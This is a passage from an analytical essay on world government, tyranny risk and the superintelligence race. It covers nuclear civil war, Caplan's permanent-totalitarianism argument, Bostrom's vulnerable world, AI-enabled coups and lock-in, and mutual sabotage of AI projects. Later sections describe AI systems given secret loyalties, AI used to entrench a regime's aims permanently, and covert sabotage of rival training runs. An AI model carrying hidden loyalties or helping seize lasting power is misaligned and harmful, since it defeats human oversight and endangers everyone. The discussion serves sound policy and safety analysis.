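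The Soviet breakup is also the closest the world has come to a civil war with large nuclear arsenals on both sides. In August 1991 hardliners held Gorbachev in Crimea for three days and cut him off from the system for authorising a nuclear launch. When the union ended that December, there were long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. About 1,900 of the warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept the means to launch them.

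The other three republics sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect their borders. Russia broke its promise to Ukraine 20 years later by annexing Crimea, and no authority could make it withdraw. Members of a future union will probably remember this if asked to hand over their nuclear weapons.

In a milder case, French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle in April 1961, while a nuclear device was awaiting a test in the Algerian desert. The French exploded it during the revolt, perhaps partly to keep the rebels from seizing it.

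In both countries the crisis ended before it tested whether deterrence works in a civil war. Deterrence might work as well there as Waltz thought it does between states, but between states it depends on knowing who controls the weapons and where to strike back. In a civil war a missile base could change sides overnight, and retaliation might kill as many supporters as enemies. No civil war has yet been fought with nuclear weapons on both sides, so there is no precedent for judging how likely such a war would be to stay conventional.

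## The objection that a world state could become a permanent tyranny

A government strong enough to prevent a nuclear civil war might also be too strong for anyone to remove. Kant expected a universal despotism to collapse, but some recent writers think one could last for a very long time. A few consider such a lasting despotism a worse danger than the wars that unity would prevent.

### Why earlier tyrannies ended

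The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known version of the argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He first notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and it fell in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live more normally and began to move towards a market economy. Regimes of this kind may always decay, which would make them terrible but temporary, or these ones may merely have been unlucky, in which case a later one could learn from their mistakes.

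Caplan thinks the key to a totalitarian regime's survival is succession, because a founder's heirs are often less committed than the founder. A regime could try to keep its future leaders loyal by shutting out foreign ideas, but then it would also miss foreign science and methods, and could fall dangerously behind its rivals. If it lets future leaders learn from abroad, some of them will notice that people live better there. In *What the Future Holds*, an Econlib preview of the chapter, Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. Alexander Yakovlev is a good example of such a leader. He studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada before helping to design the Soviet reforms of the 1980s.

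North Korea is harder for Caplan to explain. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, passing power from father to son twice, next door to a much richer and freer country. The regime chose isolation and the country fell far behind, as the dilemma would predict, but its nuclear weapons protect it from the usual penalty for falling behind. So a tyranny may be able to escape the dilemma even in a divided world.

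A world state would remove the dilemma, because it would have no rivals. Nobody could invade it either. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia stopped the Khmer Rouge, who had murdered about a quarter of the country's people in four years, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career advice group 80,000 Hours.

Leaders of a world state would still die, but technology might also solve the problem of succession. Medicine could keep a dictator alive for much longer, personality tests could screen out disloyal successors, and surveillance could expose plots against the leadership. Caplan therefore sees great danger in any technology that makes succession easier and in any political movement towards world government.

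### What the 5% estimate means

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. This is an overall judgement rather than the output of a model, and he admits in a post on Econlib that it involves guesswork.

The 5% figure covers every future, including those in which no world government forms, so it understates the danger for anyone deciding whether to create one. If there is a 20% chance that a world government will form in that time, and a tyranny this long-lived is impossible without one, then a 5% chance overall means a 25% chance once a world government exists.

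80,000 Hours estimates the risk at below 1% for roughly the next century. This is close to the guess of 5% over ten centuries, which is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. 80,000 Hours got its estimate by multiplying the chances of several steps. For one step, it gives a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to lock in his rule a 5% chance of success. This chance is low partly because the group expects the rest of the world to resist, but in a world state there would be no other countries to do so.

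In a forum discussion titled *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, one participant doubts that people would submit to any such system for more than a hundred years. Another replies that a regime might use genetic engineering to make people more docile, or read their minds to find rebels. Both are guessing about technology that does not exist. But no government has ever kept the same aims for anything like a thousand years, or about 40 generations, so the burden of proof seems to fall on those who think one could.

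Caplan concludes that people who call for unity against global threats should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat." He also says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

### Leaving as a check on government

Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports free trade and nearly open borders, sees tyranny as only the worst danger of a world government. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, he argues that even a democratic world government would lack an important check, because nobody could leave it. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy. People deciding whether to move to another country have good reason to compare governments carefully, because their decision determines which one they live under. The possibility that workers and businesses will leave also discourages governments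 from taxing or regulating them too heavily.

Somin adds that free countries influence others by example. He credits the West's example with helping to end communism in eastern Europe, and thinks the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged those in Latin America.

Totalitarian states usually forbid their citizens to leave, even though those citizens most need to be able to. East Germany built a wall to keep its people in. But in 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans left that way, and the wall came down within months. Emigration did eventually act as a check on the East German state, but it required one country to open its border and another to take people in.

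A world government might also make it easier to move between regions by abolishing the border controls that now keep most people where they are. Somin accepts this, but points out that many governments restrict movement even inside their own countries. People who moved to another region would also still be under the same central government.

He also warns that small yearly risks add up. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, it would have about a 63% chance of becoming one within a century. (Somin gives 37%, but that is the chance that it would stay democratic.) He suspects that the yearly risk would be higher than 1% at first, because most of the world's people have lived under democracy only briefly or not at all. He puts the chance of full totalitarianism, which goes further than dictatorship, at far less than 50% within a century or two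 of a world government's founding.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom has the opposite worry, that the world may not survive without stronger government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom proposes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

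Three features define the semi-anarchic default condition. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where their vital security is at stake. Third, people and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

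The lack of policing matters most if mass destruction becomes easy. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) argues that almost every new technology can be used to harm as well as to help, and becomes more powerful for both as it improves, so one person might eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. This assumes that defences will not keep up.

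### A safe first strike

Bostrom's second example concerns great-power war. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had forces, especially missile submarines, that could retaliate after a surprise attack. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroyed other warheads over a wide area, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and survive more or less unharmed, which Bostrom calls a "safe first strike". Fear alone could then start a war, even if neither side wanted anything from the other. This is an extreme form of the first-strike problem in the bargaining models.

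Bostrom writes that the solution becomes trivial with effective global governance. A global authority would ban the weapons and send inspectors wherever it needed to, perhaps keeping some weapons itself in case a state tried to rebuild its arsenal. He thinks biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or AI might one day create the same kind of danger.

The solution is trivial only once the authority exists. In a world with a safe first strike, each side would have to keep its missiles ready during the negotiations, and might suspect that the other was using the talks to prepare an attack. Setting up such an authority may therefore be more dangerous in a world that needs it more. This is one reason Bostrom doubts that states can wait until a black ball appears.

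The Cold War also provides some evidence that states can leave such a situation without a common government. Submarines and protected missile silos, which the two superpowers built for their own safety, reduced the early advantage of striking first. The superpowers may have been lucky to survive until then, and the next dangerous weapon may not have a similar remedy.

### How much surveillance, and who controls it

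Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" for stopping dangerous individuals. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Surveillance at home would do little to stop states from attacking one another, and he thinks it might make such attacks more likely. The bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

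Bostrom doesn't recommend all this, though critics often read him as if he did. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that it gives a reason to strengthen global governance, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is. He doesn't judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against. One of those, close to Caplan's, is that a harmful ideology or special interest might capture a world government and never allow anyone to try an alternative.

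Defenders of open technological progress argue that dangerous inventions often have more than one remedy. Vaccines, better masks or a stronger immune system might protect people from an engineered disease without surveillance cameras, and faster research could bring such remedies sooner. However, an attacker needs to release a disease only once, while a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone, so discovering both at the same time might not be enough.

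Another reply is that a world government would have the same bad incentives as existing governments, and no competitors. Governments often worsen problems they could easily solve, because a small group gains a lot and everyone else loses a little. Many subsidise farming that damages the environment, for example. To stay in power, a world government might suppress useful inventions that could strengthen its opponents, while developing the most dangerous weapons for itself. If it used nuclear weapons against a region that tried to break away, it would cause the kind of disaster it was created to prevent. This seems the more serious reply, because it applies even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

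The comparison between the two dangers depends mostly on how long each lasts. A disaster that killed 15% of 8 billion people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years, would destroy 48 billion years of life. A thousand-year tyranny over a population of 8 billion that halved the value of each year of life would do as much harm as the loss of 4,000 billion years. Even a 1% chance of the tyranny is therefore about as bad as an 83% chance of the disaster.

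The "half" is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that the disaster happens only once and that humanity recovers. If a black ball would cause extinction, or if disasters kept happening, the comparison could easily reverse. Somin argues more generally that if we should take precautions against unlikely environmental disasters, we should also take them against unlikely political ones.

### What AI changes

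Caplan wrote before modern AI, which could help a tyrant with much more than succession. Every dictator so far has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 the Soviet hardliners who had detained Gorbachev failed partly because soldiers would not attack the Russian parliament. A dictator with sole control of an army of machines would not need soldiers to agree to such an attack.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that nobody else would notice until it was too late. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack other computers and design weapons.

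A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in a world polity, whose members would have to trust a neutral force to protect them. If one country's engineers had trained the machines in that force, the other members would want proof that the machines had no secret loyalty. Current methods of inspecting AI systems cannot provide that proof.

Surveillance also used to need many people. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, besides its informers, for a population of 16 million. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take more than 45 million staff, some of whom might change sides. AI could do most of this work. It could also do much of the work in the economy, and rulers who no longer needed people's labour or taxes would have less reason to bargain with them.

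The most radical change would be to a regime's goals, which normally drift over time, even if its institutions survive, because human successors have their own ideas. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could prevent this drift. A regime could store a detailed description of its aims digitally and put AI systems in charge of carrying them out. It could keep copies in many places, compare them regularly and trust the majority version. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that most of them were corrupted at a given check would be about 0.03%. With five copies, it would be about 0.001%.

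Finnveden and his co-authors thought that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. An authority with that much support and power would be a world polity.

Copying a set of aims exactly is much easier than making a machine follow them. Developers still cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and a system that behaves well today may interpret the same instructions differently in a situation its makers did not foresee. Such a machine might replace a dictator who handed it power. But progress on this problem would remove that obstacle for tyrants too.

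### One target or several

AI also affects how much safety separate states provide. Suppose that five great powers each have a 0.2% chance a year of an irreversible AI-enabled coup, and that these risks are independent. Over a century, each has about an 18% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, but the chance that all five do is about 0.02%. If they formed a single world polity with the same yearly risk, the chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny would be about 18%.

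But with five separate powers, the chance that at least one becomes a permanent tyranny is about 63%. If AI gave that power an overwhelming lead, it might conquer the rest. Dividing the world is therefore much safer than uniting it if each power can defend itself, but possibly more dangerous if the first tyranny can conquer the others. Caplan's case for separate states assumes that they can survive beside a tyranny, and AI might make that false.

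### Killing by governments

Governments also kill large numbers of people outside war. In *20th Century Democide*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel used "democide" to mean genocide and mass murder by governments. He found that the governments that had each killed at least a million people murdered over 151 million in total by 1987, while the century's wars had killed about 38.5 million people in battle by then. He concluded that the more power a government has, the more it will both make war on others and murder its subjects.

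If this is even roughly right, the break-even calculation omits most of the danger. A world government could prevent every war and still cause more deaths than the wars would have.

The totals are very uncertain, however, and depend on which deaths are counted. Rummel later raised his figure for the whole century by half, from 174 million to 262 million. He added 38 million deaths in Mao's famine, which he had previously left out, and 50 million for killings under colonial rule.

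Scholars have also criticised Rummel's use of sources. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, found that his estimates for communist Yugoslavia relied largely on hearsay and on claims by very biased authors. These claims affected the middle estimates he used in his statistics. For example, if careful studies suggest 100,000 deaths and a hostile exile claims 1 million, the midpoint is 550,000, even though no good evidence supports it.

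The genocide scholar Barbara Harff criticized Rummel's main book in a 1990s review but later defended it against some of the criticism. She treats democide as broader than genocide, so his totals are not comparable with counts of genocide alone. According to *Rudy Rummel*, a profile from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, both liberals and realists embraced the work, while writers of various backgrounds attacked it harshly.

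Even with better numbers, the comparison with war would be hard to interpret, because battle deaths exclude civilians and many of the worst government killings took place during wars. Nazi Germany murdered most of its victims in countries it had invaded. A world state would have no countries to invade, so it might kill fewer people. Still, one of the lower estimates, from 80,000 Hours, puts the deaths from totalitarian atrocities in the tens of millions, and perhaps over 100 million, which is comparable with the two world wars combined.

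A *permanent* tyranny also might not kill at the same rate. The Soviet and Chinese governments killed far more people while they were transforming society by force than they did afterwards. A regime with nothing left to fear might kill very few people and still control everyone's life.

### Whether tyranny replaces war

A secure world tyranny might well have no wars. Rebels would have no foreign support and nowhere to hide, and the government would know about anything they planned.

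An insecure tyranny could be much more violent than a secure one. If the ruler still depended on human generals, they might fight over the succession, as they often did in Rome. The risk of war would probably be highest in the early years, after the regime had become oppressive but before it could reliably crush all opposition.

The prospect of permanent rule could also cause a war before the world unites. States that lose a war today can often hope to recover. Poland lost its independence in 1795 and regained it in 1918. If defeat or union might mean permanent subjection, a state has more reason to fight while it still can.

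The earlier example of an enforcer makes it possible to estimate how much more. There, fighting was worth 5, and disarming in return for 0.6 of the benefits each year was better only if the yearly chance that rivals would capture the enforcer was below about 2.2%. That assumed that a captured enforcer would never become neutral again. Now suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of winning it back. If V is the value of disarming, x is the yearly chance of capture, and the state discounts each future year by a tenth as before, then

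V = 0.6/(0.1 + 0.474x).

This stays above 5 as long as x is below about 4.2%. Technology that made capture irreversible would therefore roughly halve the risk the state would accept.

So tyranny and transition risk are linked. Even a well-intentioned plan for unity frightens the states it needs to persuade if it offers no way out. Credible protection against tyranny would make the union better to live under and might also make war less likely.

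### Limits on a world government

The protection that supporters propose most often is federalism. Bostrom's argument fits this quite well. It supports an authority that can prevent great-power war and control the most destructive inventions, but it gives no reason to let the same authority run schools or set taxes on companies. (It could also support one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency, which would offer much less protection.)

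Somin doubts that such limits would last. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government's power has grown, and politicians of all parties tend to ignore federalism when it gets in their way. Crises make this worse, and a world authority would exist largely to deal with crises. All three countries have remained democracies, however, so his examples show that central power tends to grow, not that it usually ends in tyranny.

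Letting members keep some forces of their own would make a dictator's task harder, but it would also risk a larger internal war, like the American Civil War.

A world state could also divide control at the centre by requiring several officials from different regions to consent to any order to use force, and by having separate groups inspect the AI systems that carry out those orders. Suppose there are five officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot. If any three can give an order, the plot succeeds about 0.9% of the time. If all five must agree, it succeeds only 0.001% of the time. But if each official also has an independent 10% chance of refusing a necessary order, requiring all five would block that order 41% of the time, compared with 0.9% if only three are required. Unanimity therefore gives more protection against a dictator, but it would often leave the government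 unable to act, like the United Nations Security Council.

A world authority could also have a time limit. Goertzel wanted his AI nanny to give up power within 200 years. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they gave up their power. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Caesar had himself made dictator for life. By then the armies were loyal to their generals, and the republic had no force that could make a general give up power.

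The same difficulty affects Bostrom's suggestion that governments might build a surveillance system in advance but leave most of it switched off until they need it. He admits that this could make oppression more likely, because whoever came to power later would find the system ready to use.

AI might make a time limit easier to enforce. If a regime could use machines to preserve a dictator's aims, a federation could in principle use them to guard its constitution, and order them to stop obeying any official whose term had ended. The founders would have to trust the machines completely and get the rules right the first time, or leave later generations a way to change them, which a would-be dictator could also try to use.

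## Whether a race for superintelligence would provoke a preventive war

Negotiated limits on a world government would protect nobody if one state could impose its rule without negotiating. A state that built superintelligence well before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. But its rivals would still have their armies and nuclear weapons while it was building the superintelligence, and they might attack before it finished.

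The preventive-war condition from the bargaining models helps to show when they would. A declining state attacks if p − dq > (1 − d)(1 + k), where p is its chance of winning now, q is its chance later, k is the share of the prize that war would cost each year, and d is the value it puts on a benefit next year compared with the same benefit today. This formula works only if the state could still expect something from a later war. If superintelligence would leave it with nothing, the most it can get by waiting is the whole prize for one year, and it attacks if

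p − k > 1 − d.

With d = 0.9, the rival's chance of winning has to exceed the cost of war by more than 0.1. A rival with an even chance would attack if war cost a tenth of the prize but not if it cost half. So even a total shift in power is not enough by itself to cause a war. The rival must also believe that the shift is coming and have an attack that is likely to work at a bearable cost.

### The case for winning the race

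The best-known argument for trying to win the race is *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is very fast.

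He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the country that lost the race. The winner might use better sensors to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had left.

He thinks China could still win by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms or even a finished model. He fears that its government would use superintelligence to conquer other countries and make its own rule permanent. He also wants a long American lead for safety, because a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months to check that it could control its machines, while a two-month lead would not. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful", because either side could gain so much by suddenly breaking it. He thinks the United States should instead use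 its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear weapons.

Both of his historical comparisons are weaker than they look. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent years building its advanced weapons and training soldiers to use them. The American nuclear lead did not stop any other great power from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested their own before the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970.

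Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the technology, his argument has another problem. If a two-year lead means complete dominance, q for China is close to zero, and Chinese leaders can work this out as easily as Americans can. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung observe that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war. He also seems to assume that the United States could then intimidate the Chinese government, or disarm and overthrow it, with acceptable losses.

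### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with Aschenbrenner about the stakes but think a bid for monopoly would be a terrible mistake. They argue that rivals would be at the leader's mercy if it kept control of its superintelligence, and that everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Promises of good behaviour would therefore not reassure those rivals.

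In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, this was the commission's top recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues picture such a project as a desert compound that satellites could see and missiles could hit. They also expect that a large part of its staff would have to be Chinese nationals, because so many of the best researchers are.

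"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals will disable any state's project to gain a monopoly on superintelligence before it is complete. If every leading state knows this, none has much reason to try. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. An attacker could choose from increasingly aggressive steps.

| Step | Examples |
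|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power stations that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

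The early steps make this different from ordinary preventive war. Bribing an engineer costs far less than an invasion, so k may be tiny, and even a state that would never risk a nuclear exchange could be willing to act. The model is Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's equipment for enriching uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect a project well enough to escape the threat. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also not protect the project from hackers or disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

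"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that deterrence would have to be maintained. Each state has to know that its rivals are ready to act and what each step means, or it might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war. It also needs a way to tell whether a data centre is being used to pursue superintelligence or only to run chatbots. The paper suggests inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. It also recommends that states build data centres far from cities, and that they keep advanced chips away from smugglers because extremists might not respond to threats. Finally, it proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

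Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some attacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might blame a bug. That would reduce the risk of retaliation, but it seems to conflict with the rest of their advice, because a government that blames a bug has not learned that its rival is willing to attack. A government that suspects sabotage whenever something breaks, on the other hand, might retaliate for an accident.

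### Whether the threat would work

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack before its rival finishes building superintelligence. The attacker must therefore know roughly how far the rival has got. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that automated research might fit a decade of AI progress into a year. At that speed, a rival could make two and a half years' worth of progress in the three months a government might take to confirm its spies' reports.

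Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, made several objections in 2025, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. If these objections are right, an attacker would have to choose between a conventional attack with a low p and a nuclear one with an enormous k.

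Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reached a similar conclusion in the post "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work". They doubted that states could see each other's progress clearly or be confident that sabotage would stop it. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more sympathetic to the idea, but argued that it needed changes, including clearer limits that applied earlier in development, before it could deter anyone.

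These objections are much stronger against physical attacks than against covert sabotage, which states already practise. But sabotage may only delay a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), prefer deterrence to racing but doubt that deterrence could permanently halt AI progress. They also warn that if leading projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A frightened government would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. Laboratories could gradually bring this about through ordinary security improvements, which they all have good reason to make.

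Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, would accept that risk. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, whoever develops AGI first. This is nearly the opposite of keeping data centres vulnerable. Resilience lowers a rival's p, which should make attack less tempting, but it also weakens any threat from the rival that was restraining the United States.

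Poor intelligence could also cause an attack on a project that posed no threat. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. Stopping one ship would have fallen far short of war, and the incident had nothing to do with superintelligence. But a data centre's purpose is harder to check than a ship's cargo, and a government that feared an intelligence explosion would have little time to check it.

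### The Manhattan trap

Supporters of racing might reply that the United States has no choice. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) don't claim that either assumption is true, but argue that if both are, a race is too dangerous to be worth running.

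On these assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might still avoid war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. It might keep the project secret, but the project would need too many chips, researchers and power plants to hide. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race, but this requires a very close race, in which neither side would have time for safety.

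Spying creates a similar dilemma for the United States. If China can steal American research, the United States spends money on a lead it can't keep. If the research is secure, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman expect any attack to be limited, perhaps to hacking or conventional missiles, because an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence. The attacker would be gambling that the war stayed small. Katzke and Futerman also mention a war game about AI races in which the states that were behind regularly went to war. This is only weak evidence about real governments, because the players weren't risking real countries.

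In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider equally bad. On these numbers the leaders should go ahead, but the example leaves out the risk of war. If racing also brings a chance w of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of going ahead is 10% + 90% × w. This exceeds 20%, and so reverses the decision, once w is above about 11%.

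Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China, and finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

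The argument that a race would provoke a preventive war is weakest on timing. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if military power jumped suddenly, because otherwise other states could keep up or intervene. But a sudden jump would give a rival little warning. The rival would have to attack a nuclear-armed country because of what that country's computers might do next year, and few governments have gone to war on a forecast that uncertain.

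### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons

In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that the shift in power would be nearly that large. Nuclear weapons matter so much, he argues, because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why even a far stronger country could not safely invade North Korea, and an AI boom that made the American economy many times larger would not change that.

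A leading state could escape this only with a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped nearly all of them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. If the rival had 100 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy all of them only about 37% of the time. Even at 99.9%, at least one weapon would survive in about one attempt in ten.

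Superintelligence could improve those odds, but Fearon thinks the defender could worsen them again in many ways. The defender could build decoys, keep its control systems off all networks, or choose its plans by tossing coins, which no machine could predict. Its submarines could hide in inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If the enemy had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country in advance, as people smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

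If Fearon is right, q hardly falls. Take a state whose chance of winning is 0.5 today and would be 0.45 after its rival built superintelligence. With d = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the left side of the condition is 0.095 and the right side is 0.11, so the state would not attack. But the leader could not force its nuclear-armed rivals into a world polity either. Fearon's argument therefore implies that a war over superintelligence is less likely, and that winning the race is less likely to unite the world.

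Fearon's argument is persuasive about the weapons and defences that people can now imagine. It is less persuasive about speed, because hiding bombs or building new submarines takes years and an intelligence explosion might take months, although the leader would also need time to turn its ideas into hardware. Fearon accepts that even a modest improvement in first-strike weapons could make a crisis more dangerous, because each side might fear that the other was about to use them. He also admits that he has no answer to a machine that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison may be apt, but it gives no reason to expect any particular outcome.

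Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks preventive attacks are more plausible now than during the Cold War. The superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up channels to communicate, whereas the balance in AI can change within weeks or months. A government that believed its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might attack on incomplete information, even if Fearon was right that they weren't.

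### Who would attack, and what they would have to believe

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Burdette and Demelash of RAND. It lists the factors that push states towards preventive attack and applies them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

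This reverses the usual picture, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader, but it is consistent with the condition. A state that alone had AGI might have new weapons that gave it a high p and a low k, and it would know that its advantage was temporary. The United States was in a similar position between 1945 and 1949, when Russell wanted it to threaten the Soviet Union with war. It did not attack, which fits the finding that the overall risk is low. But an attack to preserve a monopoly could also be the first step in conquering the world, so the danger would not end when someone won the race.

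Even a low probability of preventive war can matter a great deal. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues cite the same crisis as evidence that a government may risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think a government would be most likely to take that risk if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

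Otherwise they see good reasons to doubt that a race would provoke a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless. The historical record supports these doubts. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. But in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it.

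The condition can show how confident a state must be that its rival's project will succeed before attacking is better than waiting. Suppose the state has an even chance of winning a war today. It will keep that chance if the project changes nothing, but will get nothing afterwards if the project succeeds. With d = 0.9, attacking beats waiting only if the state is sure enough that the project will succeed.

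| Share of the prize that war costs each year (k) | Chance of success that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Above 17% |
| 0.2 | Above 26% |
| 0.3 | Above 44% |
| 0.4 or more | None |

If an attack is cheap, a moderate suspicion is enough to justify it. If it would probably lead to nuclear war, even certainty is not. (As in the earlier example, the leader can offer the whole prize for a year to buy time. A less generous leader would make attack more attractive.)

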